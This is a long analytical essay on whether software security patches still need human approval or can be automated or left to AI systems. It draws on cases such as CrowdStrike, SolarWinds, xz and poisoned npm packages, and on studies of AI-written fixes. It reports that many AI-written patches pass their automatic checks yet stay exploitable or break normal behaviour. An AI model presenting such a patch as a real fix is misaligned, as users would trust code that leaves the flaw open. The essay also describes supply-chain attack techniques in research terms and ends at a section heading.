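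At the hospital, ten days of approval add very little risk because few attackers can reach the device. Removing approval has an expected gain of about $1,080 and an expected cost of $5,000.

The hospital's answer would change if its staff found an intruder in the network. If the 30-day chance of an attack on the device rose to 5%, waiting ten days for approval would add about $53,000 to the expected losses. The hospital would have good reason to patch immediately, or to disconnect the device if patients could do without it. A dollar figure can't fully represent the harm to a patient whose monitor fails, whether the cause is an attacker or a bad update. The hospital may also want to avoid an update that could stop every monitor at once, even if the average loss is small.

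## From automatic updates to AI systems that decide

The calculations for the web server and the hospital device did not specify what would replace the approver. A company could hand the decision to a fixed rule, to the software's vendor or to an AI system. All three could save the same number of days, but they give people different chances to stop a bad update.

### Degrees of delegation

| Who or what decides | Who can stop a patch, and when | What people can undo |
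|---|---|---|
| A person approves each patch | The approver, before installation | The installation, if the software allows removal |
| An AI system ranks patches and a person approves them | The approver, before installation | The installation, but not an attack through a flaw that the system ranked too low |
| People approve a policy and software applies it | Administrators, by changing the policy beforehand or pausing the rollout | The installation, if the software allows removal |
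| The vendor pushes updates | The vendor, during the rollout; customers, if they opted out beforehand | The update, if the vendor still offers the older version |
| An AI system chooses the machines and the time | People who set limits beforehand or notice a problem in time | The installation, but not an outage it caused |
| An AI system writes and deploys its own fix | People who withhold permission to deploy, or notice a problem in time | The change to the code, but not any data it damaged or exposed |

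Approved policies and vendor updates are forms of automated deployment, while the last two rows of the table are autonomous deployment.

One way to tell automated from autonomous deployment is to ask whether staff can predict what the system will do with a given patch. With a fixed rule, they can. The default settings in N-able's *Approval Policy*, for example, automatically approve critical and security updates for Microsoft software, hold drivers for manual approval, and ignore upgrades. AI agents are less predictable. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, two scans of the same code by the company's flaw-finding tool can return different results because the agent adapts its analysis to each run. An agent that chose what to install in the same way would be just as hard to predict.

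Security Boulevard draws a looser distinction, in which automation follows instructions and autonomy adapts to changing conditions. But software that follows a fixed rule can also respond to conditions. If it halts a rollout because more than 2% of the first machines patched have crashed, it is still applying a limit that people chose.

Many customers want to be able to intervene after an update has started. In a survey by Automox, 44% of respondents feared unauthorised changes, 43% said they would trust an autonomous system more if it had automatic rollback, and 42% said the same about a pause button. Both features are useful, but rolling back a bad update doesn't recover the orders a shop lost in the meantime.

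### Browsers and Windows

Google's Chrome browser installs new versions by default, without requiring the customer's approval. Google widens each release gradually over a few weeks. It can also switch some features and fixes off remotely, according to its *Updates technical document* (2021).

According to Google's *Manage Chrome updates (Chrome Enterprise Core)*, a company's administrators can turn updates off, hold the browser at a chosen version, or go back to one of the three latest major releases. After a rollback, users who don't synchronise their data lose whatever they stored on the device between the update and the rollback.

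In September 2026 Chrome began releasing a major version every two weeks instead of every four, a change announced in *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026). If Google keeps the three-release limit on rollbacks, administrators on the normal channel will be able to roll back only about half as far in time as before.

Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing updates on company computers, lets administrators choose automatic or manual approval for each type of update, according to Microsoft's *More control for Windows Autopatch updates* (2026). Microsoft recommends automatic approval for security updates, so a person has to approve them only if the company has asked for manual approval. Microsoft says computers that no Autopatch policy covers get all the latest updates.

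Automatically approved updates can still be slow to install, because a company can defer them to give itself time to spot problems. In one of Microsoft's examples, a computer waits five days before Autopatch offers it an update and then has two days to install it. A company with no deferral and an approver who answers within a day would finish sooner. Administrators can override the deferral by expediting an urgent update, but somebody has to decide that it is urgent.

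Stopping a rollout also takes time. Pausing a release in Autopatch doesn't remove the update from computers that already have it, and a pause ordered for a group of computers can take up to eight hours to reach them. Suppose 500 computers an hour are installing a faulty update, and an administrator notices and orders a pause after two hours, when 1,000 computers have it. If the pause takes the full eight hours to arrive, the total will reach 5,000.

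Microsoft also gives machine learning a small part in these decisions. Its *Windows updates API overview* says the company uses machine learning during upgrades to Windows 11 to identify computers that are likely to have problems, and can hold the upgrade back from them. The model's mistakes can therefore only delay an upgrade or fail to hold back one that people had already approved.

In May 2026 Microsoft turned on hotpatching, which applies security updates without a restart, for eligible computers that had no policy of their own. Companies could opt out, and their existing deferrals still applied, according to the announcement, *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default* (Tulip, 2026). In a comment below it, one administrator wrote that a whole team had read it repeatedly and still found it hard to tell whether the change would affect them, which would make it hard to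 decide whether to opt out.

### Endpoint tools sold as autonomous

Companies also buy separate tools to patch their endpoints, which are the laptops, servers and other machines on their networks. Tenable sells one as "autonomous patch management", built on technology from Adaptiva, Deepak Kumar's company. Tenable describes the product as policy-driven automation that customers can adjust with deployment waves and approval workflows, so the customer's settings determine whether a person must approve a patch. When it follows policies set by the customer, the product provides automated deployment, even though Tenable calls it autonomous.

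Tanium, another seller, gives each patch a confidence score based on how often it installed successfully and whether computers then crashed more or slowed down. Tanium's *Autonomous patch management* includes a step for approving and scheduling patches, so a person can use the score as advice. The company also offers to carry out its recommendations automatically.

A company might decide to install every patch that scores above a set threshold. Its staff couldn't say months ahead which patches would qualify, but they could work it out from each patch's record. Deployment would still be automated, because people chose both the measure and the threshold. It would be autonomous if an AI agent could decide that a patch below the threshold was urgent enough to install anyway.

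### AI systems that write the fix

Google's CodeMender, OpenAI's Codex Security and Anthropic's Claude Security work at an earlier stage. They search a program's source code for flaws and propose fixes. All three were still in preview or beta testing in late 2026, and their makers tell customers that a person must review a fix before it goes into the code.

CodeMender entered public preview in July 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. It builds the customer's program and runs an exploit against it to confirm that a flaw is real. It then writes a patch, tests it, and uses a language model to check whether the program still does what it should.

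Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* advertises that CodeMender will "eliminate manual verification and patching", but the same page describes "a strict human-in-the-loop governance model" in which a developer must approve each change before it enters the shared code. Even when CodeMender runs unattended in an automated process, it delivers its patch as a list of proposed changes. A customer could write a script that applies those changes without anyone reading them, so the approval rule works only if customers follow it.

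Codex Security also doesn't change the customer's code directly. OpenAI explains in *Codex Security* that a proposed patch can become a pull request, the usual way programmers ask colleagues to accept a change. It advises customers to review these requests as they would any others, and to have a second AI tool check that the fix hasn't broken anything.

With Claude Security, someone has to click "Fix" on a reported flaw before Anthropic's coding tool starts work on it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, a person must also review and approve every patch.

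Google has started sending CodeMender's patches to open-source projects through OSS-Fuzz, its free service that finds bugs by feeding programs unusual input. The service automatically attaches a patch to eligible bug reports, and the project's maintainers decide whether to use it. Google engineers check each patch first, but *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) calls this a temporary measure for the beta phase. When these checks end, the maintainers may be the only people who review the patches.

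AI handles more of the process at Anthropic. Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude writes about 80% of the code added to the company's shared codebase, and that an internal version of Claude merges more than half of all code. Human engineers still have final approval. These figures cover all code, and security patches are presumably a small part of it.

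All these repair tools can shorten the time before a patch exists, but they don't make a vendor's customers install it any faster.

### What the argument from speed supports

When a vendor has published a patch, a rule can eliminate the approval delay. If the company that spent 20 of its 30 days on approval installed security updates as soon as they passed its tests, it could finish in ten days. If an AI system approved each patch instead, the company would still need those ten days for everything else. Speed is therefore a direct argument for automated deployment wherever the time saved is worth the additional bad updates.

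Letting an AI system decide is justified only if there are cases in which a rule would be too slow or would have nothing to install. A rule can be too slow if it depends on information that arrives late. For example, a rule that sped up only the patches for flaws in CISA's catalogue would have waited five days to act on PHP2Shell. An AI system that read the public notice on the first day could have recognised that the flaw was urgent because it affected software behind most websites.

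A person or a simpler rule could also decide which updates to install. For example, a company could install every security update for its internet-facing servers on the day it appears. AI judgement helps more when the company can't test or install everything that quickly and has to choose. Even then, a person can approve the AI system's proposed order in a few minutes. Letting the system act alone gains speed only when nobody is available to approve, such as at three in the morning, and waiting would be dangerous.

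A company could limit this authority to patches that would be installed anyway under its rules. If Autopatch were going to install an update in five days, an AI system might be allowed to install it tonight instead. The system could not choose an unapproved update or write its own. At worst, it could install an approved update before other customers had found its faults, which could still be serious.

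### A browser, a custom application and an abandoned library

A browser update leaves almost nothing for an AI system to decide. Google publishes the update, and Chrome installs it by default. Chrome's source code is public, so attackers can read a fix before users receive it. Mason and Ravichandran give this risk as one reason for Chrome's two-week release cycle. The main delay on the customer's side is the restart needed for the fix to take effect, which users may put off. Administrators can force a restart after a fixed period, so a rule is enough here too. Companies that can't keep up with a new version every two weeks can use a slower release channel.

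A fix that breaks a custom application is harder to handle by rule. Suppose a company's ordering system depends on an old PHP feature that a security update removes. If the update goes to a test server first, an automatic test can detect the failure and halt the rollout. But the company's server is then still vulnerable, and somebody has to decide whether to keep taking orders on it.

If losing the ordering system costs $50,000 a day, and the server is as likely to be attacked as the web server in the earlier example, the first day without the patch adds about $14,000 in expected losses. The company should keep the system running while it looks for a solution. If the risk were four times as high, it should shut the system down. People can write this comparison into a rule beforehand, but they would need a good estimate of the risk from a flaw nobody had yet seen. Andrey Lukashenkov's advice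 to handle custom applications case by case makes sense here.

An AI system could make that comparison quickly, but a manager who knew the business could probably make it within an hour. Rewriting the application to work with the update may take weeks, so AI could save far more time by proposing the changes for a developer to review than by deciding to keep the server running.

The case for AI judgement is strongest for abandoned libraries, which are packages of code that other programs still use although nobody maintains them. If someone finds a flaw in one, no vendor will publish a patch, so automatic updates have nothing to install. OSS-Fuzz can't solve this either, because there is no maintainer to accept its patch.

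A company that uses the library could replace it or repair its own copy. According to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*, CodeMender works on any source code the customer copies into its workspace and can start from flaws another scanner found. Anthropic's terms are narrower: they allow customers to scan code they own and have the necessary rights to, and exclude open-source projects outside their own codebase. A copy of the library built into the company's product may qualify, but the public version would not.

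Suppose CodeMender writes a fix in one day and a developer needs two more to review it. The company might never have had a fix without AI, so the need for speed is a strong reason to let AI write one. It is a much weaker reason to deploy the fix without review, because that would save only two days. The fix would also be private to one company, so no other customers could find its faults first.

The manager of a small business with no programmers could be asked to approve the AI system's fix but would have no way to judge the code. Unless the business can pay an outside developer to review it, the manager's approval would add a delay without catching many errors. The business could still require a backup and a trial on one machine before the fix is installed on the others.

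## What human approval catches and misses

Like the small-business manager who can't judge an AI-written fix, most approvers can rarely judge a patch by its code, because vendors usually deliver patches as compiled files. According to premise 5, the attacks avoided by dropping approval outweigh the control cost, which includes losing whatever approvers catch in ordinary updates written by people.

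An approver who tests a patch on a spare machine may find that it crashes, and one who checks where it came from may discover that an attacker made it. Approvers also know things that vendors don't, such as which night the payroll runs. If an installation goes badly, the company knows who approved it and can ask why. The delay can help even if the approver does nothing, because other customers install the patch in the meantime and may run into its faults first.

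### How often updates go wrong

Beattie and colleagues found that vendors had revised or withdrawn 18% of the patches they studied, but those patches are more than 20 years old. *Implementing technology change*, a review by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, gives a rate that is more useful to a single organisation. It covers more than a million changes that financial firms made to their systems in 2019, and 1.6% of them caused an incident. At that rate, a company that makes 20 changes a month would have about four incidents a year. These changes included new features as well as patches, so the rate for security patches alone could be higher or lower.

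Most of the incidents were minor, and only 14% affected customers. But failed changes caused 24% of the incidents that firms rated as high severity, and 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents.

Small updates can also break things. Many open-source projects change only the last digit of the version number to mark a fix that should be compatible with everything before it. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of Java packages that found incompatible changes in such releases. A rule that approves updates by version number will therefore let some breaking changes through.

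Whether a trial catches a fault depends on what the testers try. In January 2026 a Windows update stopped some business computers from shutting down, which a tester with an affected computer would have noticed on the first evening. An update in October 2025 disabled USB keyboards and mice in the recovery screen, which people use to repair a computer that won't start. A company could have tried that update on healthy computers for a week without noticing the fault.

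### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes computers that kept restarting.

CrowdStrike's program, which it calls a sensor, runs partly in the core of Windows, where one error can crash the whole machine. New versions of the sensor go first to CrowdStrike's staff, then to early adopters, then to other customers, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also sends small content files that describe new attack techniques for the sensor to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the July update was one of these files. Customers who had kept their sensors a version behind received it along with everyone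 else.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch introduced in February. One type of content file had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The tests and the first few files that CrowdStrike released all used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor did not need the missing value in those cases.

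One of the July additions checked the 21st field for specific content. CrowdStrike's automatic validator passed it because the validator was also written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

No customer could have found this mistake by reading a description of the file, but almost any trial on a real machine would have exposed it. So would a short wait, because CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes and machines that connected later were unharmed. A rule that held content files for two hours would have protected a customer as well as any human approver could have, but it would also have delayed every new detection by two hours.

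In response, CrowdStrike corrected the number of values, made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and extended its tests to every new file. It also began releasing content files to increasingly large groups of machines and let customers choose when and where to install them.

### When all the machines fail together

The CrowdStrike failure was so harmful partly because the machines failed at the same time. Suppose a hospital has 100 computers, and each has a separate 1% chance of failing after an update. On average one computer fails, and the chance that ten or more fail is less than one in a million. If instead the update has a 1% chance of crashing all 100 computers and otherwise works perfectly, the average is still one failed computer per update, but one update in a hundred leaves the hospital with no working computers.

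One broken computer might cost the hospital $1,000, since staff can work around it, but losing all 100 might cost $1 million because the hospital would have to cancel operations. The expected loss per update is then about $1,000 in the first case and $10,000 in the second. A company that uses the break-even condition should therefore consider both how likely a bad update is and how many machines it would stop at once.

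Slow approval gives some unplanned protection against this. If a thousand hospitals approve an update on different days, a serious fault will disrupt the first few, and the rest will hear about it before approving it. If they all install the update automatically within the hour, they lose that protection unless the vendor releases it in stages.

### Malicious updates from trusted sources

Careful approval can completely miss a malicious update. In 2020, hackers working for Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in SolarWinds' network-management software after breaking into the systems used to build it. SolarWinds signed the infected updates and distributed them as usual from March. Up to 18,000 customers installed them, including several US government departments. The security firm FireEye discovered the backdoor in December while investigating a breach of its own network.

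The updates had a genuine signature and did what customers expected. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks before it contacted the attackers, so a short trial would probably have revealed nothing. Even an approver who took a month would have approved the updates eight months before the backdoor was discovered.

Waiting did help in the case of xz, a compression tool included in most Linux systems. An attacker spent years winning its maintainer's trust and then, in early 2024, hid a backdoor in two releases. The backdoor let the attacker into servers through SSH, the program that administrators use to log in to them. It took five weeks to discover, according to the blog post *On dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025).

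By then the backdoor had reached the test versions of several Linux systems, but hardly any of the stable versions that most servers run. In Debian, for example, a version of Linux maintained by volunteers, a new package enters the unstable version, moves to the testing version after two to ten days, and reaches the stable version only through a separate release process (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package managers need to cool down*). A commenter in a forum discussion of *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* recalled that a Debian user found the backdoor because SSH logins had become slower.

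Nesbitt thinks that Linux package maintainers tend to notice an obviously malicious script. They missed the well-hidden backdoor in xz. In the thread that carlana opened on *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, one commenter argued that maintainers can check a package only superficially, and that Linux users are safer mainly because they get everything late. The xz case fits the commenter's view better than Nesbitt's.

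### Poisoned packages in 2025 and 2026

Programmers build much of their software from packages downloaded from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A new version becomes available worldwide within seconds, and nobody has to review it first. An attacker who steals a maintainer's account can publish a malicious version and wait for other people's automatic tools to install it. By June 2026, self-spreading programs were compromising hundreds of packages a week, according to Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems adds dependency cooldowns to counter supply chain attacks*.

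The registries usually remove the malicious versions quickly. The removal times below come from Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns*, Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) and TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*.

| Package | Date | How long the malicious version lasted | Source |
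|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, a tool for building software | August 2025 | 4–5 hours | Schneider |
| Tensorlake, for running AI agents | 8 October 2026 | Detected after about 11 minutes, then removed | Mishcon de Reya |
| LiteLLM, for connecting to AI models | 21 October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI | Help Net Security |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, first version | 17 November 2026 | 31 minutes | TechRadar |
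| Microsoft Agent Framework, second version | 17 November 2026 | About 8 minutes | TechRadar |

Attackers can do a great deal of harm in a few hours. The Nx attackers stole passwords, keys and other secrets from thousands of developers. After an earlier attack on LiteLLM, in March 2026, researchers linked a stolen archive to 2,488 corporate domains. Removing the package afterwards doesn't recover what the attackers took. Under some conditions, cancelling a stolen access token even made the Tensorlake malware erase the victim's files.

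An approver who took a day to answer would have kept out every version in the table without examining any. Catching them by examination would have been harder, because they often had the usual signs of a trustworthy update. Mascellino's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* (2026) reports that in June 2026 attackers put backdoors in 32 packages under Red Hat's official name on npm. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions that all had valid provenance, a signed record of where the software was built.

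Researchers at Bloom Security found another way to get valid provenance. If a maintainer had renamed or deleted the code repository that npm trusted, anyone could register the old name and publish the maintainer's package from there. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) says nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw before GitHub, which owns npm, fixed it.

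LiteLLM's release process had an approval step. In October the attacker used one engineer's stolen account to start the release, a second engineer's account to approve it and a third to delete the records. A careful customer might have noticed that the build record listed a repository called Berri-AI instead of BerriAI, but software that compares the two names would detect the extra hyphen every time.

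### Whether approvers look at what they approve

Large firms often send important changes to a change advisory board, a committee that reviews them before installation. The FCA found that these boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed in 2019, and that some rejected nothing all year. It suggested that many boards act as "flight control", which presumably means keeping changes from colliding rather than checking whether each one is sound. The hospitals did something similar when the Australian health agency needed their agreement to downtime.

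A high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the changes, because staff may fix or drop a weak proposal when they expect the board to question it. The rate also doesn't show how many incidents the board prevented. Suppose a board approves 950 of 1,000 proposed changes, a rate of 95%, and 36 of the 950 cause incidents, which is the 3.8% that the FCA found for major changes. If the board chose the 50 rejected changes at random, it prevented about two incidents. If all 50 would have caused incidents, it prevented more than half of the incidents that would otherwise have happened.

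Major changes caused incidents more than twice as often as changes in general, although firms examine them more closely. Major changes are also more complicated, so this isn't evidence against approval. Emergency changes are a better comparison because firms shorten some of the review for them. They caused new incidents 1.5% of the time, about the same as other changes, so the shorter review did no obvious harm. But the FCA warns that firms may not have counted a new incident when they already had one open for the same problem.

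Some of the FCA's other findings favour oversight. Firms had fewer failures if their arrangements for governing changes had been in place for more than a year. They also did better if they judged the risks using both technical and business knowledge, the kind of local knowledge a vendor lacks. These are correlations, and well-run firms may simply be better at both overseeing changes and avoiding failures.

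In open-source projects, approvers often don't respond. Tanaka and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which projects accepted only about a third of the updates that an automatic tool proposed. Developers worried about incompatible changes and struggled to work out what an update would do. In a 2023 study, scripts had accepted about 8% of the updates proposed by Dependabot, GitHub's updating tool, so people may not have looked at those.

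AI coding agents add to the installations that nobody reviews. Bloom estimates that they install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting those packages' dependencies. Approving each one would mean reviewing about 16 every working day.

### Waiting without an approver

If approval protects companies mainly by delaying updates, a rule can impose the same delay. A cooldown is a setting that stops a tool from installing a new version until it has been public for a fixed number of days. William Woodruff, an open-source developer, argued for cooldowns in November 2025. He examined ten attacks and found that in eight, the malicious version was a threat for less than a week. A seven-day cooldown would have stopped those eight, and a 14-day cooldown all but one. The exception must have been xz, whose malicious version was public for five weeks.

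Nesbitt counted five JavaScript package managers that added a cooldown within six months, and Dependabot now waits three days unless a project opts out. Few projects had chosen to wait before that became the default. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects adopted a cooldown in the first ten months, usually set to seven days. Of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from a code-checking tool, so software often prompted even the decision to wait.

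Ten attacks are a small sample, and it includes only attacks that someone has discovered. Recent time-to-exploit figures have a similar weakness. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes a group that had been publishing malicious npm packages since August 2023. A seven-day wait does not protect against a package that stays up for months before anyone reports it.

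The more common objection is that cooldowns work only while other people don't use them. Beattie and colleagues had admitted this about their own ten-day wait. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, argues that people who wait use everyone else as unpaid testers, most of whom never chose the risk. He thinks registries should hold every new version for a few days before anyone can install it. Security companies could scan it during that time, and the registry could notify the maintainers, who would learn of any release they had not made.

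Woodruff replied in carlana's thread that people who wait are mostly relying on security companies, which are paid to find malware and don't need victims to find it. He said scanning uncovered the attacks on LiteLLM and on Trivy, a security tool, in early 2026. The later cases support him, since 11 and 31 minutes leave little time for victims to notice and report a theft. If everyone waited a week, scanners would probably still find most poisoned packages within hours.

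However, a user running the software found the xz backdoor, which scanners had not detected. If all users of Debian's unstable and testing versions had waited longer to update, it would probably have been found later. insanitybit also points out that attackers have so far assumed their targets update quickly. If cooldowns became standard, attackers would have more reason to write malware that looks harmless to scanners and stays inactive for a month. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks.

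Cooldowns also have technical gaps. A developer who installs a package by hand, outside the project's settings, may bypass the wait without realising it. For GitHub Actions, which are scripts for building and testing software, Dependabot counts from the date of the code change rather than the date of release. Nesbitt notes that a version prepared 100 days ago and released yesterday would pass a seven-day cooldown. Programmers can set the date of a code change themselves, so an attacker could presumably backdate it.

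### When the update is a security fix

A seven-day cooldown delays security fixes as well as malicious updates. Attackers exploit some n-days within that week, and AI agents may increase the share. In its guidance on AI, the NCSC tells organisations to apply updates quickly but also warns of malware in major open-source packages, according to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*.

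Patching late can also lead to a poisoned release. Help Net Security reports that LiteLLM suspects its attacker got in through a recently patched vulnerability. If that is right, and the attacker got in after the patch was available, installing it sooner would have prevented LiteLLM's poisoned release.

The obvious compromise is to delay ordinary updates and let security fixes through immediately, as Dependabot already does. To estimate the benefit, suppose a company installs 1,000 package updates a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious, and that someone always discovers the malicious ones within a week. Suppose also that 20 of the 1,000 updates fix serious flaws, and that leaving one of those flaws open for a week carries a 0.2% chance of a break-in.

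| Policy | Malicious updates installed | Break-ins caused by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Install everything at once | One in 10 years | None |
| Wait seven days for everything | None | One in 25 years |
| Exempt security fixes, and attackers disguise none of their updates as fixes | None | None |
| Exempt security fixes, and attackers disguise half of their updates as fixes | One in 20 years | None |

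If both kinds of incident do equal harm, exempting security fixes from the wait is better than delaying every update, provided attackers disguise fewer than 40% of their malicious updates as security fixes. The numbers are invented, but a real company would also have to ask how easily an attacker can get the exemption.

Attackers may find it fairly easy to abuse the exemption that lets security fixes skip a cooldown, the waiting period before a new release is installed. insanitybit describes how an attacker who controls a package could publish a malicious version and then get a CVE number for a flaw in the previous one. Tools that exempt security fixes would install the malicious version faster than any other update. insanitybit gives no example of an attacker doing this. Attackers had little reason to try it while most projects installed every update immediately, but cooldowns give them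 one.

The exemption can also miss a real fix. Tran and colleagues found that open-source fixes often appear before their CVE entries. If a project releases such a fix straight away, a tool that relies on CVE entries will treat it as an ordinary update and hold it for the full seven days. An attacker's AI agent could compare the old and new versions on the first day to look for the flaw.

Exempting publishers instead of individual updates is also risky, because attackers can take over a trusted publisher's account. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, delays automatic extension updates by two hours, but extensions from trusted publishers, including Microsoft, skip the wait. In November 2026, attackers used Microsoft's account on PyPI, a different registry, to publish malware, and they did it again two minutes after PyPI quarantined the first version.

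The balance also depends on where an update comes from. An attacker would have to break into Microsoft's build systems to put malicious code in a Windows update, as attackers did at SolarWinds, but may need only one maintainer's password to put it in an npm package. Waiting to install a Windows update therefore protects a company mainly against faults, which a trial may find in a day, so there is a good case for installing Windows security fixes quickly. The case for waiting is much stronger for packages from a public registry.

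The exemption is also where a person's approval could be most useful. The company in the example would have only 20 security fixes a year to consider, while the other 980 updates waited automatically. The approver could help without reading any code, by asking whether someone outside the project had confirmed the flaw and whether the company used the part of the package that contained it. If either answer was no, the update could wait seven days like the rest.

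## What is given up when an AI system decides

An AI system could answer the approver's two questions about a security fix in seconds. If the company also lets the system act on its answers or write the fix, the loss of control described in premise 5 grows. The company then depends on the AI system's judgement as well as the vendor's, and the system has enough power over the company's machines to do serious damage.

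### How a wrong fix passes its tests

An AI system that writes a fix usually checks that the changed program still compiles, that the exploit used to demonstrate the flaw no longer works, and that the project's existing tests pass. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes one such system, calls a patch "plausible" if it stops the exploit and passes the tests. A plausible patch can still be wrong, because there may be other ways to exploit the flaw, and the tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test.

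*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from PHP. The function range(), which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed if one endpoint was a number and the other an empty list. PHP's developers corrected the condition that decides whether to treat the endpoints as text. A more defensive fix would add a check just before the crash and return an error unless both endpoints are text. Both fixes stop the crash and pass PHP's tests at the time. But PHP lets programmers use a number and a numeral stored as text as the endpoints, such as 9.9 and '0', and the defensive fix would break every program that does so.

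A fix can also fail to remove the flaw. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives into a folder, and attackers could name an archived file so that it was written outside that folder. In 2016 the developers added a check on the destination. The check stopped the reported attack but compared only the opening characters of the folder names, so it accepted a neighbouring folder whose name began the same way. The developers closed this gap more than nine years later, according to Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2PATCH*.

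People wrote that fix, but AI agents are prone to the same mistake because they tend to change the code where the program crashed, even if the error is elsewhere. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 92 flaws that developers had fixed outside the functions named in the crash report. In 64% of its patches for these flaws, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol edited one of the named functions and still blocked the exploit.

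### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of AI systems that repair software without human help was the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours on 53 software projects. The teams could not touch their systems during the final. The scored projects contained 63 known flaws, most of them invented for the contest so that no model could have seen the answers in training.

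*SoK* (Zhang, Park et al., 2026) analysed the competition results, including the organisers' manual checks of the patches. About 84% of patches from the winner, Team Atlanta, and 79% from the runner-up, Trail of Bits, were correct. All of Shellphish's patches were correct, probably because it filtered them strictly and happened to patch easier flaws. Two other teams scored only 32% and 23%, mainly because they submitted bursts of invalid patches on one or two projects.

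The scoring rules gave teams little reason to be careful. A system lost only 6% of its points for a project if half of its submissions were wrong. A company that deployed patches with that error rate would lose much more, so the same systems might be more accurate if their makers tuned them for real use.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two other AI agents on the 63 flaws under laboratory conditions. Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent running a model from 2025, produced 53 patches that passed the automatic checks, but reviewers found 20 of them (38%) wrong. They also rejected 26 of 57 (46%) from MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent built for patching. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and another introduced a memory leak.

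Many of the researchers belonged to Team Atlanta, so they were partly judging their own system, but they shared drafts with all the finalists and used the organisers' data. Georgia Tech, the team's university, reports that the paper was a runner-up for the distinguished paper award at USENIX Security, a leading conference.

### Stricter checks in 2026

Members of Team Atlanta repeated the laboratory test in February 2026 with newer agents and read all 630 resulting patches. Their paper, *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), reports that the best agents fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws correctly, but about 20% of their patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. Across all the agents, 145 patches passed the checks but were wrong. Of these, 55 changed what the program normally did, 38 treated the symptom, and 28 added a check that was too weak. Some had more than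 one fault.

Shen and colleagues set harder tasks, using 213 flaws whose root cause was not where the program crashed. They moved the flaws into newer code so that agents could not repeat a fix from memory. They then attacked each patched program with variations of the exploit and checked whether it handled ordinary inputs in the same way as a correctly repaired version. The three best agents blocked the original exploit more than 97% of the time. Between 75% and 82% of their patches also blocked the variations, and only about half passed every check.

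Iranmanesh and colleagues had one AI agent fix a flaw and a second agent try to exploit the patched program through the same weakness. In 41 of 101 runs, the second agent succeeded after the patch had blocked the first exploit. The rate ranged from 31% to 47% across the four models they tried. These are upper limits, because some of the successful attacks may have been the first exploit in a slightly different form.

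| Experiment | Patches had already passed | Further check | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, two most successful contest systems | Their makers' own checks | Review by hand | 16% and 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval | Build, exploit and existing tests | Review by hand | 38% and 46% |
| Team Atlanta, best agents of February 2026 | Build, exploit and existing tests | Review by hand | About 20% |
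| Le and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 | Exploit | Tests written by the software's developers | 33% |
| Shen and colleagues, three best agents | Exploit | Variations of the exploit and comparison of behaviour | About half |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Exploit | Attack by a second AI agent | 41% of runs |

The experiments used checks and flaws that differ too much for these figures to be averaged. A patch that fails the developers' tests may still be secure, and Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws that are easy to patch badly. Even so, a company that deployed AI-written fixes because they passed the usual checks should expect at least one in five to be wrong in some way. None of these experiments tested how well an AI system chooses which vendor patches to install, or when, so that judgement remains largely unmeasured.

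*Why LLMs Fail* (2026) reports a much lower success rate, with only 24.8% of the AI-written patches it examined fully correct. About half neither fixed the flaw nor kept the program working, and ordinary tests would catch most of those. Another 33 patches (10.3%) are more worrying because they passed every functional test but left the program exploitable.

If attackers are copying one published exploit, a patch that blocks only that exploit may protect a company for several days. Le and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a patch which stops the exploit but breaks something else is "strictly worse than no fix at all" because it gives false assurance. The danger is that the company will close the case after patching and remove its other protections. If one AI agent can find a way round the patch, as in the P2Patch experiment, an attacker's agent may find it too.

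### Privileges that an attacker could use

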